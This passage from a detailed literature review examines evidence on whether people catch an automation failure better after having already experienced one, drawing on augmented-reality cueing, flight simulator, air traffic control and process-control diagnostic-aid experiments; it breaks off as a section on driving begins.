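"Equivocal" was a fair description of the evidence, which came from few experiments, none designed mainly to compare first failures with later ones. But the results may conflict less than the word suggests. If the effect depends on whether people miss the first error and then learn that they missed it, it should appear in some experiments and not in others. Testing this would require an experiment that kept the task the same and varied only the feedback.

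### Wrong arrows in augmented reality

Cueing research revived with augmented-reality headsets, which overlay computer graphics on the wearer's view of the room. Warden and colleagues used a HoloLens 2 headset to test what happens when a cue is sometimes wrong. They built 48 objects out of coloured toy blocks and arranged them in a half-circle around the participant, on a shelf, a table and the floor. On each trial, the participant studied a picture of one object for five seconds and then had to find it.

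Participants searched with each of three cues and with no cue. One cue was an arrow that kept pointing towards the supposed target as the wearer's head turned. Another was a small overhead map of the room with the target highlighted. The third was an icon, a picture of the target that stayed in view. Everyone did 12 trials in each condition, in an order that varied between participants.

The cues were always right for 28 of the 56 participants and faulty on two trials in every 12 for the other 28. On those trials, the target was missing from the room, and the arrow or map led to a lookalike that differed in two respects, such as a colour and a shape. Participants could report that the target was absent by selecting a plain blue block. The experimenters had warned the second group that the cues might not be perfectly reliable.

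With correct cues, the arrow was best for both speed and accuracy. People chose the right object 89% of the time with the arrow, compared with 80% with the icon and about 65% with no cue. When the arrow was wrong, accuracy fell to 13%. Results with the map were almost identical. With the icon, accuracy on the faulty trials was 43%. (The paper also says at one point that people correctly rejected the lookalike on 57% of these trials, but that seems to be the error rate.)

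Warden and colleagues concluded that the most helpful cue also led to the most blind following. The arrow result supports this well, but the comparison with the icon is less direct than it looks. On faulty trials, the icon still showed the correct object, but that object was missing, so participants who chose the lookalike had not followed bad advice as those using the arrow had. The researchers partly allow for this by attributing about half of the icon errors to ordinary mistakes, based on the error rate without a cue. A better baseline would be how often people with no cue chose a lookalike when the target was missing.

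The reported results combine first and later errors, but they still limit how large a first-failure effect could have been. The 28 participants each met two wrong arrows and responded correctly to 13% of the 56, or about seven. Even if all seven correct responses came on the second wrong arrow, participants would have caught only 25% of second errors, so they accepted the second wrong arrow at least three-quarters of the time.

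The limit is tighter if the three cues count as one system, since many people had already seen a wrong map or a faulty icon trial before they saw an arrow. Only about a third of participants would have used the arrow first, so only about nine of the 56 wrong arrows were a participant's first failure. Even if people missed all nine, they caught only about 15% of the rest. The icon results are much less informative, because about 24 correct responses out of 56 could mean that people caught 43% of errors both times, or that they caught none the first time and 86% the second.

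Other results also suggest that wrong cues did not make people much more careful. More checking would normally take more time, but the group with imperfect cues was no slower overall than the group with perfect ones. Imperfect cues reduced overall accuracy by about 13 percentage points. For the arrow, a fall in accuracy from 89% to 13% on two trials in 12 would account for nearly all of that, so there is little sign that people handled the other ten differently.

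Participants took longer to respond on the faulty trials with every kind of cue, so some of them probably had doubts. But they had only a five-second memory of a complicated object to check against, which limited what they could do with those doubts. Even someone who knew that the arrow was sometimes wrong had good reason to keep following it. A person who accepted every arrow would have been right on 10 of 12 trials, or 83%, while participants scored about 76% with the arrow and about 65% when searching alone.

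Warden and colleagues also mention the "perfect automation schema", the idea that people expect machines to be nearly perfect and forgive their errors less readily than a person's. If participants had thought this way and noticed the first wrong arrow, they should have followed later arrows much less. Either they did not notice the error or they kept following the arrows anyway. The procedure describes no feedback after each choice, so they quite likely did not notice. In another augmented-reality study that Warden and colleagues cite, participants often missed errors in a directional cue.

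The experiment therefore does not overturn the 2010 verdict, but it is evidence against one general version of the first-failure effect, in which a single error is enough to make people check. Other recent work on cueing has focused more on the overall harm from unreliable cues than on the order of errors. For example, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, ask how much unreliable augmented reality harms soldiers' performance.

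A small change to Warden and colleagues' design would give a much more direct test. The group with perfect cues saw 36 cues, all correct. If both groups saw a wrong arrow at the end of the session, researchers could compare a first failure with a later one on the same object after the same amount of practice. Both groups would need the same instructions, because the experimenters told the perfect-cue group that the cue was always correct.

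## Pilots and air traffic controllers facing a first unexpected event, 1980 to 2026

In the cueing experiments, participants with imperfect cues received a wrong one every few minutes. Flight simulators let researchers get closer to ordinary service, where failures are rarer. Typically, a pilot flies a series of normal approaches, and on the last one the experimenters put an aircraft on the runway or make an instrument malfunction. Researchers call such a rare departure from normal operations an off-nominal event.

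The experimenters save the surprise for last because a pilot who has just met one will probably look out for another, which would spoil the data from any later normal flights. As Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009) point out in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, this means each pilot supplies only one observation. Most of these studies are therefore single-failure experiments, with no later event for comparison.

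### Obstacles behind a head-up display

One of the earliest of these experiments tested head-up displays, which are transparent screens that show flight information over the pilot's view outside. In *Cognitive Issues in Head-Up Displays* (Fischer, Haines and Price, 1980), eight airline pilots flew a simulated Boeing 727 in low visibility, turbulence and wind shear. Each made 18 approaches with a head-up display and 13 with conventional instruments. On some approaches the display was slightly misaligned or the radio beam that guides the landing was bent, and on others there was an obstacle on the runway.

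The pilots held their flight path better with the head-up display in all conditions. But with it they took an average of 4.13 seconds to respond to the obstacle, compared with 1.75 seconds with conventional instruments, and two of the eight never saw the obstacle. The true difference is probably larger, because the averages leave out pilots who never responded.

The 1980 study had only eight pilots, and Wickens and colleagues note that its report included no statistical test of the misses. They add that Fadden, Wickens and Ververs pooled head-up display studies in 2000 and confirmed that the display makes pilots worse at detecting very rare events, although it helps with most other tasks.

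Researchers still use much the same design. In *Use of a Monocular and Binocular Head-Worn Display* (2026), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Newton, Greenlee and colleagues tested 24 crews of two airline captains in a Boeing 737 simulator. The crews landed with a head-up display or with a headset that showed the same kind of information to one eye or both. Some approaches included a runway incursion (a vehicle or aircraft where it should not be) or a failure of the flight director, which shows the pilot how to steer. Both the headset's optics and whether it served one eye or two affected how well crews detected the incursions.

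The equipment worked as designed in these incursion trials. The obstacle was an external hazard, and a pilot could miss it without trusting any machine too much. The same is true of many events in the aviation studies that later writers cite when discussing first failures.

### Pooling 25 simulator studies

By 2009 there were enough small experiments to combine. Wickens and colleagues did so because they wanted realistic miss rates against which to check a computer model of pilots' attention. They searched aviation and human factors journals, conference proceedings and NASA's report archive, and kept a study if it met four conditions:

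- It took place in a reasonably realistic flight simulation.
- It included an unexpected event, such as an engine failure or a runway incursion.
- It described the event well enough to show where the visual evidence for it was and how far the pilot expected it.
- It reported either the average time to detect the event or how often pilots noticed it.

Thirty-four studies qualified, and 25 of them, from 18 publications, gave data that the researchers could sort by features such as whether the event was visible through the window or on the instruments. The events included aircraft and radio towers near the flight path, runways that were not where the display showed them, warning lights and severe-weather alerts. Hooey and colleagues, who count 26 studies in a companion paper, add that the pilots had no training for the event and no hint of it, and that it had a clear start and called for a definite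 response.

The researchers had also planned to include real accidents, but they could not calculate a miss rate because the pilots in nearly all of the relevant reports eventually detected the problem. The flight recordings also rarely showed how long the pilots took to notice it.

The pooled miss rate is the total number of missed events across the studies divided by the total number of events. In an example from Hooey and colleagues, pilots missed one event out of 5 in one study and 30 out of 50 in another. The pooled miss rate is 31 out of 55, or 56%, while the average of the two studies' rates is 40%. Pooling by counts keeps a tiny study from having as much influence as a large one, but it also lets a single large study with an unusually hard event shift the overall result.

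Overall, pilots missed 32% of the events, all of which were clearly visible to anyone looking in the right place. The miss rates that bear on first failures are these:

| | First or only event | Later event |
|---|---|---|
| All events | 48% | 29% |
| Outside the window | 50% | 23% |
| Inside the cockpit | 41% | 41% |
| With a head-up display | 37% | 40% |
| Without a head-up display | 48% | 28% |

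There was no first-failure effect for events inside the cockpit, although the overall rates in the top row suggest a substantial effect and the second row suggests a larger one. The cockpit result matters here because the signs of an automation failure are usually on the instruments.

Wickens and colleagues found the cockpit result somewhat surprising and suspected that other differences between the studies had hidden an effect. Hooey and colleagues suggest that pilots may have come to the simulator half expecting a cockpit fault, because in real flying something goes wrong on the instrument panel much more often than something appears on the runway. If so, the first fault in the experiment was not really the first for them. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody measured what the pilots expected.

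The researchers acknowledge that the outside-window result has a problem too. Some of the studies tested a highway-in-the-sky display, which shows the planned route on a cockpit screen as a path or tunnel for the pilot to fly along. The display is absorbing and draws pilots' eyes down from the window. When the first event was outside, pilots missed it 55% of the time with the display and 33% of the time without it. More of the first-event studies than of the later-event studies used the display, so it accounts for part of the difference between 50% and 23%.

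The published rates allow a rough estimate of how large that part is. If the 50% is a mixture of the 55% and the 33%, then the share $w$ of first outside events that pilots met with a pathway display satisfies

$$0.55w + 0.33(1-w) = 0.50,$$

which gives $w \approx 0.77$. So around three-quarters of the first outside events came from flights with the display. Without those flights, the miss rate for first events falls to 33%, and the gap between first and later events shrinks from 27 percentage points to about 10. (It would be a bit more than 10 if some of the later events also came from flights with the display.)

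Some evidence suggests that the remaining gap is real. Hooey and colleagues report that pilots missed 45% of all outside events with the pathway display and 22% without it. For first events alone, the rates were 55% and 33%. The overall rates include first events, so the rates for the other events must have been lower still. This is only a rough check, because some of those other events came from studies that could not be sorted into first and later events.

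On flights with a head-up display, however, pilots missed 37% of first events and 40% of later ones. No study combined that display with a pathway display, so the pathway display does not confound this comparison, though the figures mix events inside and outside the cockpit. The size of the remaining gap also depends on which version of the analysis is used. *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009), a shorter conference paper from the same project, gives a miss rate of 26% instead of 33% for first outside events without the pathway display, which would leave only three points between first and later events. The later journal article is probably the better guide, but an effect that can shrink this much when the set of studies changes is not very solid.

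A more basic weakness is that, going by the table of included studies, only about three of the 25 contributed to both rates, so the two rates come mostly from different pilots, simulators and events. The statistical tests give very small probabilities that the difference between the rates is due to chance, but they understate the uncertainty because they treat every event as an independent observation. For example, they count 20 pilots who all failed to see the same badly lit aircraft as if each had been in a different study.

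The kind of event also made more difference than whether it came first. In four of the studies that Hooey and colleagues pooled, pilots received wrong clearances, which are instructions from air traffic control. Pilots missed 69% of the errors when the clearance arrived only as text on a screen, and 38% when a controller also read it out. That difference of 31 points is larger than the 19 points between first and later events. Some of the clearances were impossible, such as an order to climb to an altitude below the aircraft. Others were possible but inappropriate, such as an order to turn onto an occupied taxiway, and pilots missed 85% of these when they had only the text. Following a wrong clearance is very like a commission error.

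Hooey and colleagues take the expectancy result to mean that training should remind pilots of events that could happen, such as incursions at particular airports. The pooled data support this only indirectly, since the pilots who did better had experienced an earlier event, not just heard about one. The researchers also caution that many of the studies used a single pilot. If two pilots each had an independent 48% chance of missing an event, both would miss it 23% of the time. But two people in the same cockpit tend to expect the same things and may be looking at the same screen, so the true figure for a crew is probably between 23% and 48%.

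### When the aid or the autopilot fails

Experiments in which the automation itself fails are less common. *Automation in General Aviation* (Beringer and Harris, 1997) describes two that the Federal Aviation Administration ran with light-aircraft pilots. The researchers made the autopilot fail in eight ways, from a runaway trim motor, which a pilot notices at once, to a sensor that drifted slowly and pitched the aircraft down. The second experiment also tested whether a warning sound helped. The subtler malfunctions were close to silent failures. But the experiments mainly examined how pilots' responses depend on the type of malfunction, so they provide little evidence on whether pilots handle a second malfunction better than the first.

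Metzger and Parasuraman's *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005) reports the best-known experiments on air traffic controllers. Experienced, fully qualified controllers worked on a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots would choose more of their own routes and controllers would step in when two aircraft came into conflict. An automated aid warned them of upcoming conflicts. In the first experiment, the aid was reliable, and it improved the controllers' performance and reduced their workload. In the second, the aid missed one conflict, and controllers were less likely to detect that conflict than when they worked without the aid.

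This is a better test of automation than Thackray and Touchstone's in one respect, because the participants were professionals. They had years of practice at finding conflicts by eye, so inexperience cannot explain why they missed one. The comparison with manual work used the same kind of conflict, so they did not miss it simply because it was hard to see.

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey report that the controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less. The experimenters used eye movements to measure checking separately from missing, which reduces the circularity common in research on complacency. The experiment doesn't show how much looking would have been enough, or why these controllers looked less. They may have trusted the aid, or been busy with other duties that it had freed them to do.

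The review draws a similar conclusion from a study of general-aviation pilots by Galster and Parasuraman (2001). The pilots flew a simulator with an airliner-style engine-alerting system, which monitors the engines and displays a message when something is wrong. They detected fewer engine malfunctions with the system than when they had to watch the engines themselves. The result extends the 1993 laboratory finding to licensed pilots and realistic equipment.

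Both experiments compare automation with a manual baseline. They show that skilled people do worse with an aid that fails than they do by hand, but they did not test whether an earlier failure would help the same people do better the next time. Of the imaginary studies described earlier, only B resembles these experiments, because in A and C people working by hand miss the event just as often. But B also shows that an earlier failure does not help. Later air traffic control simulations with students have made the failures even rarer.

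### Two runway incursions in succession

To find out whether people improve, an experimenter has to surprise them twice. Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center did this with 60 people who were not pilots. Kennedy, Stephens and colleagues, in *Repeated Induction of Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Aviation Environment*, describe the results. (Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view because one's attention is elsewhere.)

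Each participant flew the last five minutes of a simplified landing in one of three conditions, with 20 people in each. Participants with full automation only monitored the aircraft's path and speed, those with partial automation steered with a stick while the automation held the speed, and those with no automation controlled both. Participants with full or partial automation also had to report any deviation from the planned path or speed, but none occurred.

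After three practice landings at a runway with no traffic near it, the participants began the real task. Seven vehicles were in view near the runway for about 40 seconds. About ten seconds before the end, one of them, an orange and white truck, drove onto the runway in front of the aircraft. The screens went blank just before touchdown, and a questionnaire asked whether the participant had seen anything on or above the runway. Everyone then flew the same landing again, and this time a small red and white plane flew across the runway ahead of them.

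| | Missed the truck | Missed the plane | Missed truck, saw plane | Saw truck, missed plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 17 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Partial automation | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 5 | 2 |
| No automation | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 42 of 60 | 30 of 60 | 15 | 3 |

(The paper's text names partial automation twice when it lists the people who saw the truck and missed the plane. The totals work only if the group with none was the full-automation group.)

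The improvement was mostly among people with full automation. Eight of them went from missing to seeing and none went the other way, which would happen less than 1% of the time if changes in both directions were equally likely. With partial automation, five people improved and two got worse, and without automation, two improved and one got worse, so neither group clearly improved.

The full-automation results resemble imaginary study A, in which automation does no harm at the first failure and people do better at the second. On the first landing, people with full automation missed the truck about as often as people flying by hand, with 17 misses against 15. On the second they did better. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that people flying by hand were too busy to look around and were just as busy the second time, while those who only monitored had attention to spare and began to use it. The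 workload ratings support this, since mental demand and effort went up on the second landing for people with full automation, while overall workload went down in the other two groups.

The pupil measurements fit the same account. Kennedy (2021) later analyzed the first landing in *Predicting Inattentional Blindness with Pupillary Response in a Simulated Flight Task* and found that people who reported a more demanding task had wider pupils, and that people with wider pupils were more likely to see the truck. But task demand cannot be the whole explanation, because the people flying by hand reported the most demanding task and still missed the truck 75% of the time.

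It is much less clear that the first incursion taught anyone anything. Of the 20 people with full automation, 17 did not see the truck, so they had no surprise to learn from. They then filled in a questionnaire about whether there had been anything on or above the runway. This was a strong hint about where to look next time, and the next hazard was above the runway. Kennedy and colleagues say they intended and expected the questionnaire to have this influence. Their experiment therefore shows that a pointed question can help people with attention to spare, but a real operator who misses a silent failure gets no such question.

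The two hazards also always came in the same order, and a plane crossing the runway may be easier to see than a truck driving onto it. If it were much easier, though, the people flying by hand would probably have improved more. As in the earlier studies of incursions, the automation never failed, so a person who expected the autopilot to hold its course perfectly would have been right on both landings.

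Even with the hint, half of the participants missed the second hazard. Only three of the 18 people who had seen the truck missed the plane, compared with 27 of the 42 who had not. This difference is weak evidence that noticing the first hazard helped people notice the second. Those who saw the truck were probably more observant, or less overloaded, to begin with, and would likely have done better on the second landing whatever happened on the first.

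### Faults that an autopilot hides

A working autopilot can make another fault harder to notice, because it corrects the symptoms. In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (2025), van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues tested this at Delft University of Technology with 20 professional pilots, most of them captains or first officers. The pilots flew a moving simulator that simulated a Piper Seneca, a light aircraft with two propellers.

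In one scenario, the left engine lost all its power over 60 seconds. The aircraft then tended to roll and turn to the left, which a pilot flying by hand would have to correct. When the autopilot was on, it corrected the roll. In the other scenario, ice built up and made the elevator, which controls pitch, less effective, so the nose slowly rose. The autopilot countered this by pushing the control column forward until the column reached its limit after about 92 seconds, and then the aircraft stalled. No instrument showed the icing directly. Each pilot faced both faults twice, once flying by hand and once with the autopilot.

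| | Average detection time, autopilot | Average detection time, manual |
|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | 20.4 s | 20.8 s |
| Icing | 77.7 s | 69.8 s |

The pilots eventually detected every fault. Their detection of the engine failure did not differ between the two conditions. They detected icing about eight seconds faster when flying by hand, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p = 0.058$). With the autopilot on, eight of the 20 pilots noticed the icing only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two when they flew by hand.

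The pilots' reports of what alerted them help explain why the two faults gave different results. With the autopilot on, 13 of the 20 noticed the engine failure from the manifold pressure gauge. When flying by hand, 13 noticed it from the way the aircraft moved. The autopilot had removed that clue but left them time to look at the gauges. Icing had no gauge, so the only early sign with the autopilot on was the movement of the control column. This broadly fits Rouse's 1981 suggestion, since manual control helps when it provides a cue the pilot would otherwise lack.

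In the automated icing flights, pilots were more likely to notice a cue before the stall if their hands were resting on the column. Only two of the 13 pilots with their hands there failed to notice anything, compared with six of the seven who were not touching it. Those with their hands on the column were also 23 seconds faster on average. The pilots chose where to put their hands, so the more watchful ones may have been the ones holding on, but the difference is large, and a pilot holding the column can feel the autopilot move it. Many newer aircraft have controls that do not move when the autopilot acts, which raises the concern that their pilots would miss this cue.

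Flying by hand did not guarantee that pilots would notice the icing early either. The two who noticed it late while flying manually seem to have kept correcting for it, as the autopilot does, without realising they were doing so.

The experiment provides a good comparison with a manual baseline, but the pilots had plenty of reason to expect trouble. Six of the eight flights in a session contained a fault, including two with blocked air-pressure sensors that the experimenters added as distractions, and the pilots had instructions to call out anything odd. These conditions make it unsurprising that nobody missed a fault altogether, and the detection times are probably shorter than they would be on an ordinary working day.

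Every pilot met each fault twice, so the design could have shown a first-failure effect, but Van den Eijkel and colleagues varied the order of the flights to cancel out any such effect and did not report first and second encounters separately. When asked after the second encounter, only two pilots mentioned recognising the engine failure from earlier in the session, and only one mentioned recognising the icing. The same fault had felt different because the pilot was holding the aircraft straight in one flight and the autopilot was in the other. Many had also misdiagnosed the icing as a jammed elevator, a runaway trim motor or a shift in the cargo, and only six named ice as the likely cause. Pilots who misdiagnosed the icing the first time would have learned little about it from that encounter.

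## Wrong diagnoses in process-control and life-support simulators, 2006 to 2016

The pilots in the Delft simulator had to work out for themselves what was wrong with the aircraft. In process control, where operators supervise plants that mostly run themselves, an automated aid can raise an alarm and name the fault. When the aid names the wrong fault, operators may make commission errors. From about 2006, Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied these errors with a spacecraft simulator that logged what people checked before accepting a diagnosis. One of their experiments also tested the first-failure effect more directly than the monitoring and flight-simulator studies had, by giving some participants their first wrong diagnosis at the same point in the session as others received their second.

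### A spacecraft that logs what its operator checks

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe the simulator in the most detail. It represents the life-support system of a space capsule, whose subsystems keep oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits and need no attention until something breaks. Nine faults are possible, all in the oxygen or nitrogen supply, such as a blocked or leaking valve or a defective sensor.

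When a fault occurs, a red master alarm comes on and a clock starts. The operator has to identify the cause, choose the matching repair from a menu, and control the damaged subsystem by hand during the 60-second repair. If the repair was wrong, the alarm stays red. Meanwhile, the operator also has to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute.

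The aid displays a diagnosis along with the alarm. The operator can check it against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent values, but these are hidden until clicked, and each click shows only one of them for ten seconds. The simplest faults take two readings to confirm, and harder ones take three or four. The hardest faults produce the same readings as another fault, so the operator also has to try two control actions and see how the system responds. In one experiment, the fault the aid wrongly named would have left the nitrogen flow at its standard level, but the real flow was much lower. Anyone who opened that reading and took it in could tell the diagnosis was wrong.

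The researchers worked out in advance which readings each diagnosis required. They measured checking as the share of those readings that a participant opened between the alarm and the repair order, so a person who opened three out of four scored 75%. Participants had explicit instructions to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair, which gave these experiments a clear standard that the gauge-monitoring experiments of the 1990s lacked. The log also records checking separately from errors, so researchers don't have to infer complacency from the same errors they use it to explain.

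Whether participants count as complacent still depends on which readings they are expected to check. Manzey and colleagues distinguish readings that are necessary to confirm a diagnosis from a larger set that is merely relevant to it. In their first experiment, participants opened fewer and fewer of the relevant readings as the session went on, but kept opening about 93.5% of the necessary ones. This was growing complacency if they should have checked every relevant reading, but growing efficiency if the necessary ones were enough. A click also proves only that a reading was on the screen, not that the participant took it in.

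### Following the first wrong diagnosis

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested 24 people, and according to Manzey and colleagues, 21% of them, or about five, followed the aid when it gave a wrong diagnosis. In another experiment, which Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey report in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, 17 of 23 people (74%) did so. These results explain the range of 20% to 75% that Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, give for the group's early studies.

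The table shows how many correct diagnoses people had seen in the main sessions before the first wrong one. It leaves out practice trials and people who had already seen a wrong diagnosis. The last row comes from an experiment on sleep loss at the same laboratory.

| Experiment | Correct diagnoses beforehand | Followed the first wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 11 | 17 of 23 (74%) |
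| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 | 18 of 42 (43%) |
| Second experiment, short session | 5 | 6 of 22 (27%) |
| Second experiment, long session | 20 | 3 of 22 (14%) |
| Sleep-loss experiment, daytime group | 36 | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The share of people who accepted a wrong diagnosis did not rise with the number of correct diagnoses before it. The second experiment gives the fairest comparison, because its short and long sessions used the same aid and training. Fewer people erred after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, though the difference could easily be chance. All of these runs are very short compared with those in a real plant.

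Differences in training may explain some of the variation. The second experiment included only people who had passed a 45-minute test of fault-finding by hand. The groups were also small enough that chance could have affected the results a lot.

In the first experiment of 2012, one group of 14 engineering students diagnosed every fault by hand, providing a good manual baseline. Three other groups of 14 had an aid for the middle three of five 40-minute blocks. The aid gave its only wrong diagnosis at the end of the fourth block. Thirteen of the 14 students working by hand identified that fault correctly, so it was not especially difficult, but 18 of the 42 students with the aid accepted the wrong diagnosis.

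By then the manual group had diagnosed 24 faults unaided and the aided groups only six, so some of the gap could be due to practice, but probably not most of it. The aided groups had diagnosed 81% to 86% of faults correctly in the first block, before they had the aid, and they were no less accurate when they lost it in the last block.

Each of the three aided groups had a different version of the aid. The first only named the fault, the second also listed what to do about it, and the third carried out the whole repair once the student agreed. Six, seven and five students, respectively, followed the wrong diagnosis. In Rovira and colleagues' battlefield experiment, however, wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended a decision than when it only organised the facts. The results may be compatible, because all three Berlin aids named a single fault and differed only in what happened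 next. But with 14 people in each group, the Berlin experiment could have detected only a very large difference.

Students with a few hours' practice may not behave like professional operators. Manzey and colleagues cite one realistic comparison, a study by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) of pilots using an aid for handling ice on the aircraft. When the aid was wrong, the pilots did worse than with no aid, even though they could feel through the controls that something did not fit.

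### Checking everything and still following the aid

Most of the people who made a commission error in Bahner and colleagues' experiment did not check the aid's diagnosis. During the first nine faults, all of which the aid diagnosed correctly, those who later erred opened an average of 49% of the relevant readings, while those who later caught the wrong diagnosis opened 89%.

The sleep-loss experiment supports the same conclusion. Its 32 students worked one session by day and one at night after more than 20 hours awake, and the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis at the end of the second session. Seven of the 16 students who received the wrong diagnosis by day followed it. They had opened 61.5% of the necessary readings for that fault, while the nine who caught the error had opened all of them. Only one of the 16 who received the wrong diagnosis at night followed it. Tired participants opened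 97% of the necessary readings on average, compared with 92% by day, perhaps because they knew they were tired and took more care. They also reported more effort and were slower at the icon task.

In the first experiment of 2012, however, checking did not distinguish the people who erred from those who didn't. Of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis, seven had skipped a necessary reading. The other 11, or 61%, had opened everything they needed to see that the aid was wrong. This share was lower in the group's other studies, at about a fifth in Bahner and colleagues' experiment and five of 11 in the second experiment of 2012. Reichenbach and colleagues put it at up to half in the early studies.

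The two groups did differ in how long they spent on each reading. People who caught the wrong diagnosis slowed down when the readings contradicted it, while those who followed it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the second group had checked the readings without paying attention to the values. But people slow down because they have noticed something odd, so the extra time may show only that some people noticed the contradiction, and it does not explain why others missed it.

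The researchers stopped the second experiment as soon as each participant had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Of the 11 people who accepted it, six had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not report them correctly, and three of them said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level when it was much lower. The last person remembered everything accurately but could not give a clear reason for accepting the diagnosis. Among the 77 who rejected it, only four had trouble recalling what they had checked.

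This supports the idea of looking without seeing, but the direct evidence comes from four people, and the questions came after the decision. Someone who had just accepted a diagnosis that implied a normal nitrogen flow might have remembered the flow as normal for that reason, or might have misread the value because they expected it to be normal. Manzey and colleagues consider such a bias unlikely, since the participants were well trained and the readings were unambiguous. That argument is not very strong, because even if the cause was inattention, well-trained people still got unambiguous readings wrong.

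Whichever account is right, these errors are hard to explain with a theory that covers only where people look. Something similar happens when drivers watch a hazard and do not brake. The errors also limit what a designer can achieve by making operators open the right screens.

### What an earlier failure changes

The second experiment of 2012, which Reichenbach and colleagues had first reported in 2010, had 88 participants in four groups of 22. All of them received a wrong diagnosis at the end of their session. It was the first wrong diagnosis for two of the groups. The other two had already received one at the start, followed by either five or 20 correct diagnoses. The researchers told everyone to expect five 30-minute blocks so that nobody could guess when the session would end.

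Nine of the 44 people (20%) who faced their first wrong diagnosis followed it, compared with two of the 44 (5%) who faced their second. This comparison is close to the strict test for a first-failure effect because both groups faced the failure at the same stage of the session and with almost the same practice. The published test gives a p-value below 0.03 for the difference. An exact test, which is safer with so few errors, gives about 0.05.

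The difference comes almost entirely from the short session, in which six people followed their first wrong diagnosis and nobody followed their second. In the long session, three followed their first and two followed their second. Manzey and colleagues concluded that a single failure has a lasting effect on behaviour, because people in the long session who had met an early failure went on to open 97.4% of the necessary readings, against 92.0% for the others, even as their trust ratings recovered. These data support a lasting effect on checking, but the long session had too few errors to show whether that effect still prevents them after 20 correct diagnoses.

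People can easily learn from a failure in the simulator, unlike in the gauge-monitoring task, because the alarm stays red when they order the wrong repair. The improvement therefore fits the idea that a first-failure effect depends on feedback, though the two tasks differ in many other ways.

Bahner and colleagues asked whether experiencing one kind of failure prepares people for another. Their aid could fail by giving a wrong diagnosis or by missing a fault, giving neither an alarm nor a diagnosis. During training, the aid missed two of ten faults for about half of the participants, and the experimenters made sure these participants knew about both misses. The rest received only a warning that the aid might fail. In the 100-minute main session, the aid diagnosed the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth, diagnosed the next two correctly, missed the thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis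 for the fourteenth.

| | Trained on silent failures | Warned only |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before faults | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked first silent failure | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked second silent failure | 18% | 22% |

The wrong diagnosis then fooled 74% of the participants, with hardly any difference between the two groups.

The right-hand column shows a large first-failure effect in the strict sense, since the same people used the same aid both times. The second silent failure was probably not just easier to spot, because the trained group did equally well on both. However, the numbers are small, and some data seem to be missing. The percentages imply that eight out of ten people overlooked the first failure and two out of nine overlooked the second, but the group should have had 12 members. Even if all the missing people had caught the first failure and overlooked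 the second, the share who overlooked the failure would still have fallen, but only from 67% to 42%.

Extra checking is a less certain explanation for the improvement. The trained group opened more readings while the aid was quiet, but people who caught the first silent failure had not checked significantly more than those who missed it.

Training on silent failures did nothing to protect people from a wrong diagnosis. By the time they met one, the trained participants had seen the aid fail four times and the others twice, yet most of them accepted it. A 2006 conference paper by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, which probably describes the same experiment as their 2008 article, found the converse. According to Bahner and colleagues, people who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more closely while the aid was quiet. (With only about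 five commission errors in the 2008 article, it would have been hard to show that this training prevented errors as well.)

In 2016 another team reported a similar experiment with a longer gap between training and testing. They trained 45 people for three and a half hours, each with an aid that was either fully reliable, sometimes gave wrong diagnoses, or sometimes missed faults. A week later, everyone faced both kinds of failure in a three-hour session. People who had trained with the aid that missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis, possibly because they had learned that the aid's diagnoses were always correct during training. Differences in trust between the groups disappeared during the session.

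Operators may show a first-failure effect each time an aid fails in a way they have not seen before. The single practice failure that Wickens recommends would prepare people for that kind of failure and perhaps no other. Bahner and colleagues therefore advise trainers to stage a failure of each function the aid performs. This is possible when an aid has two functions, but much harder when nobody has listed the ways it can fail.

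### A silent aid and a wrong one

In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, the wrong diagnosis always came after two silent failures, so the experiment cannot show which kind of failure is worse. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) avoided this problem by giving each kind of failure to a different group. Participants ran another process-control simulation. After several trials with perfect advice, one group received no advice and another received wrong advice. A control group never had an aid.

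Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. When advice was missing, people took longer to diagnose faults and were somewhat less accurate. Depending on the aid had therefore lost them some of their skill at diagnosis, but they could still do much of the work themselves. In the 2016 experiment, people also made many more errors when the aid misdiagnosed a fault than when it missed one.

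A missed alarm can be at least as serious as a wrong diagnosis. In Bahner and colleagues' study, 80% of the warned group overlooked the first fault that the automation missed. Operators who know there is a fault but get no advice have an obvious reason to check the readings. Those who get no alarm lack that reason, and those who get a wrong diagnosis already have a plausible answer.

Wickens and colleagues recommend that an aid indicate when its confidence is lower, so that people know when to check. This would help when the aid is unsure, but not when it is wrong with high confidence. The indication also has to reach the operator, and on the Royal Majesty it did not.

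## Drivers after long periods of reliable automation, 1999 to 2026

A driver whose car does not react to an obstacle may have three seconds to steer around it, whereas operators in the Berlin spacecraft simulator had time to open several readings before they ordered a repair. Drivers also have far less training than pilots or plant operators, and no checklist. Many of the driving studies are also single-failure experiments.

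### A merging car on an automated highway

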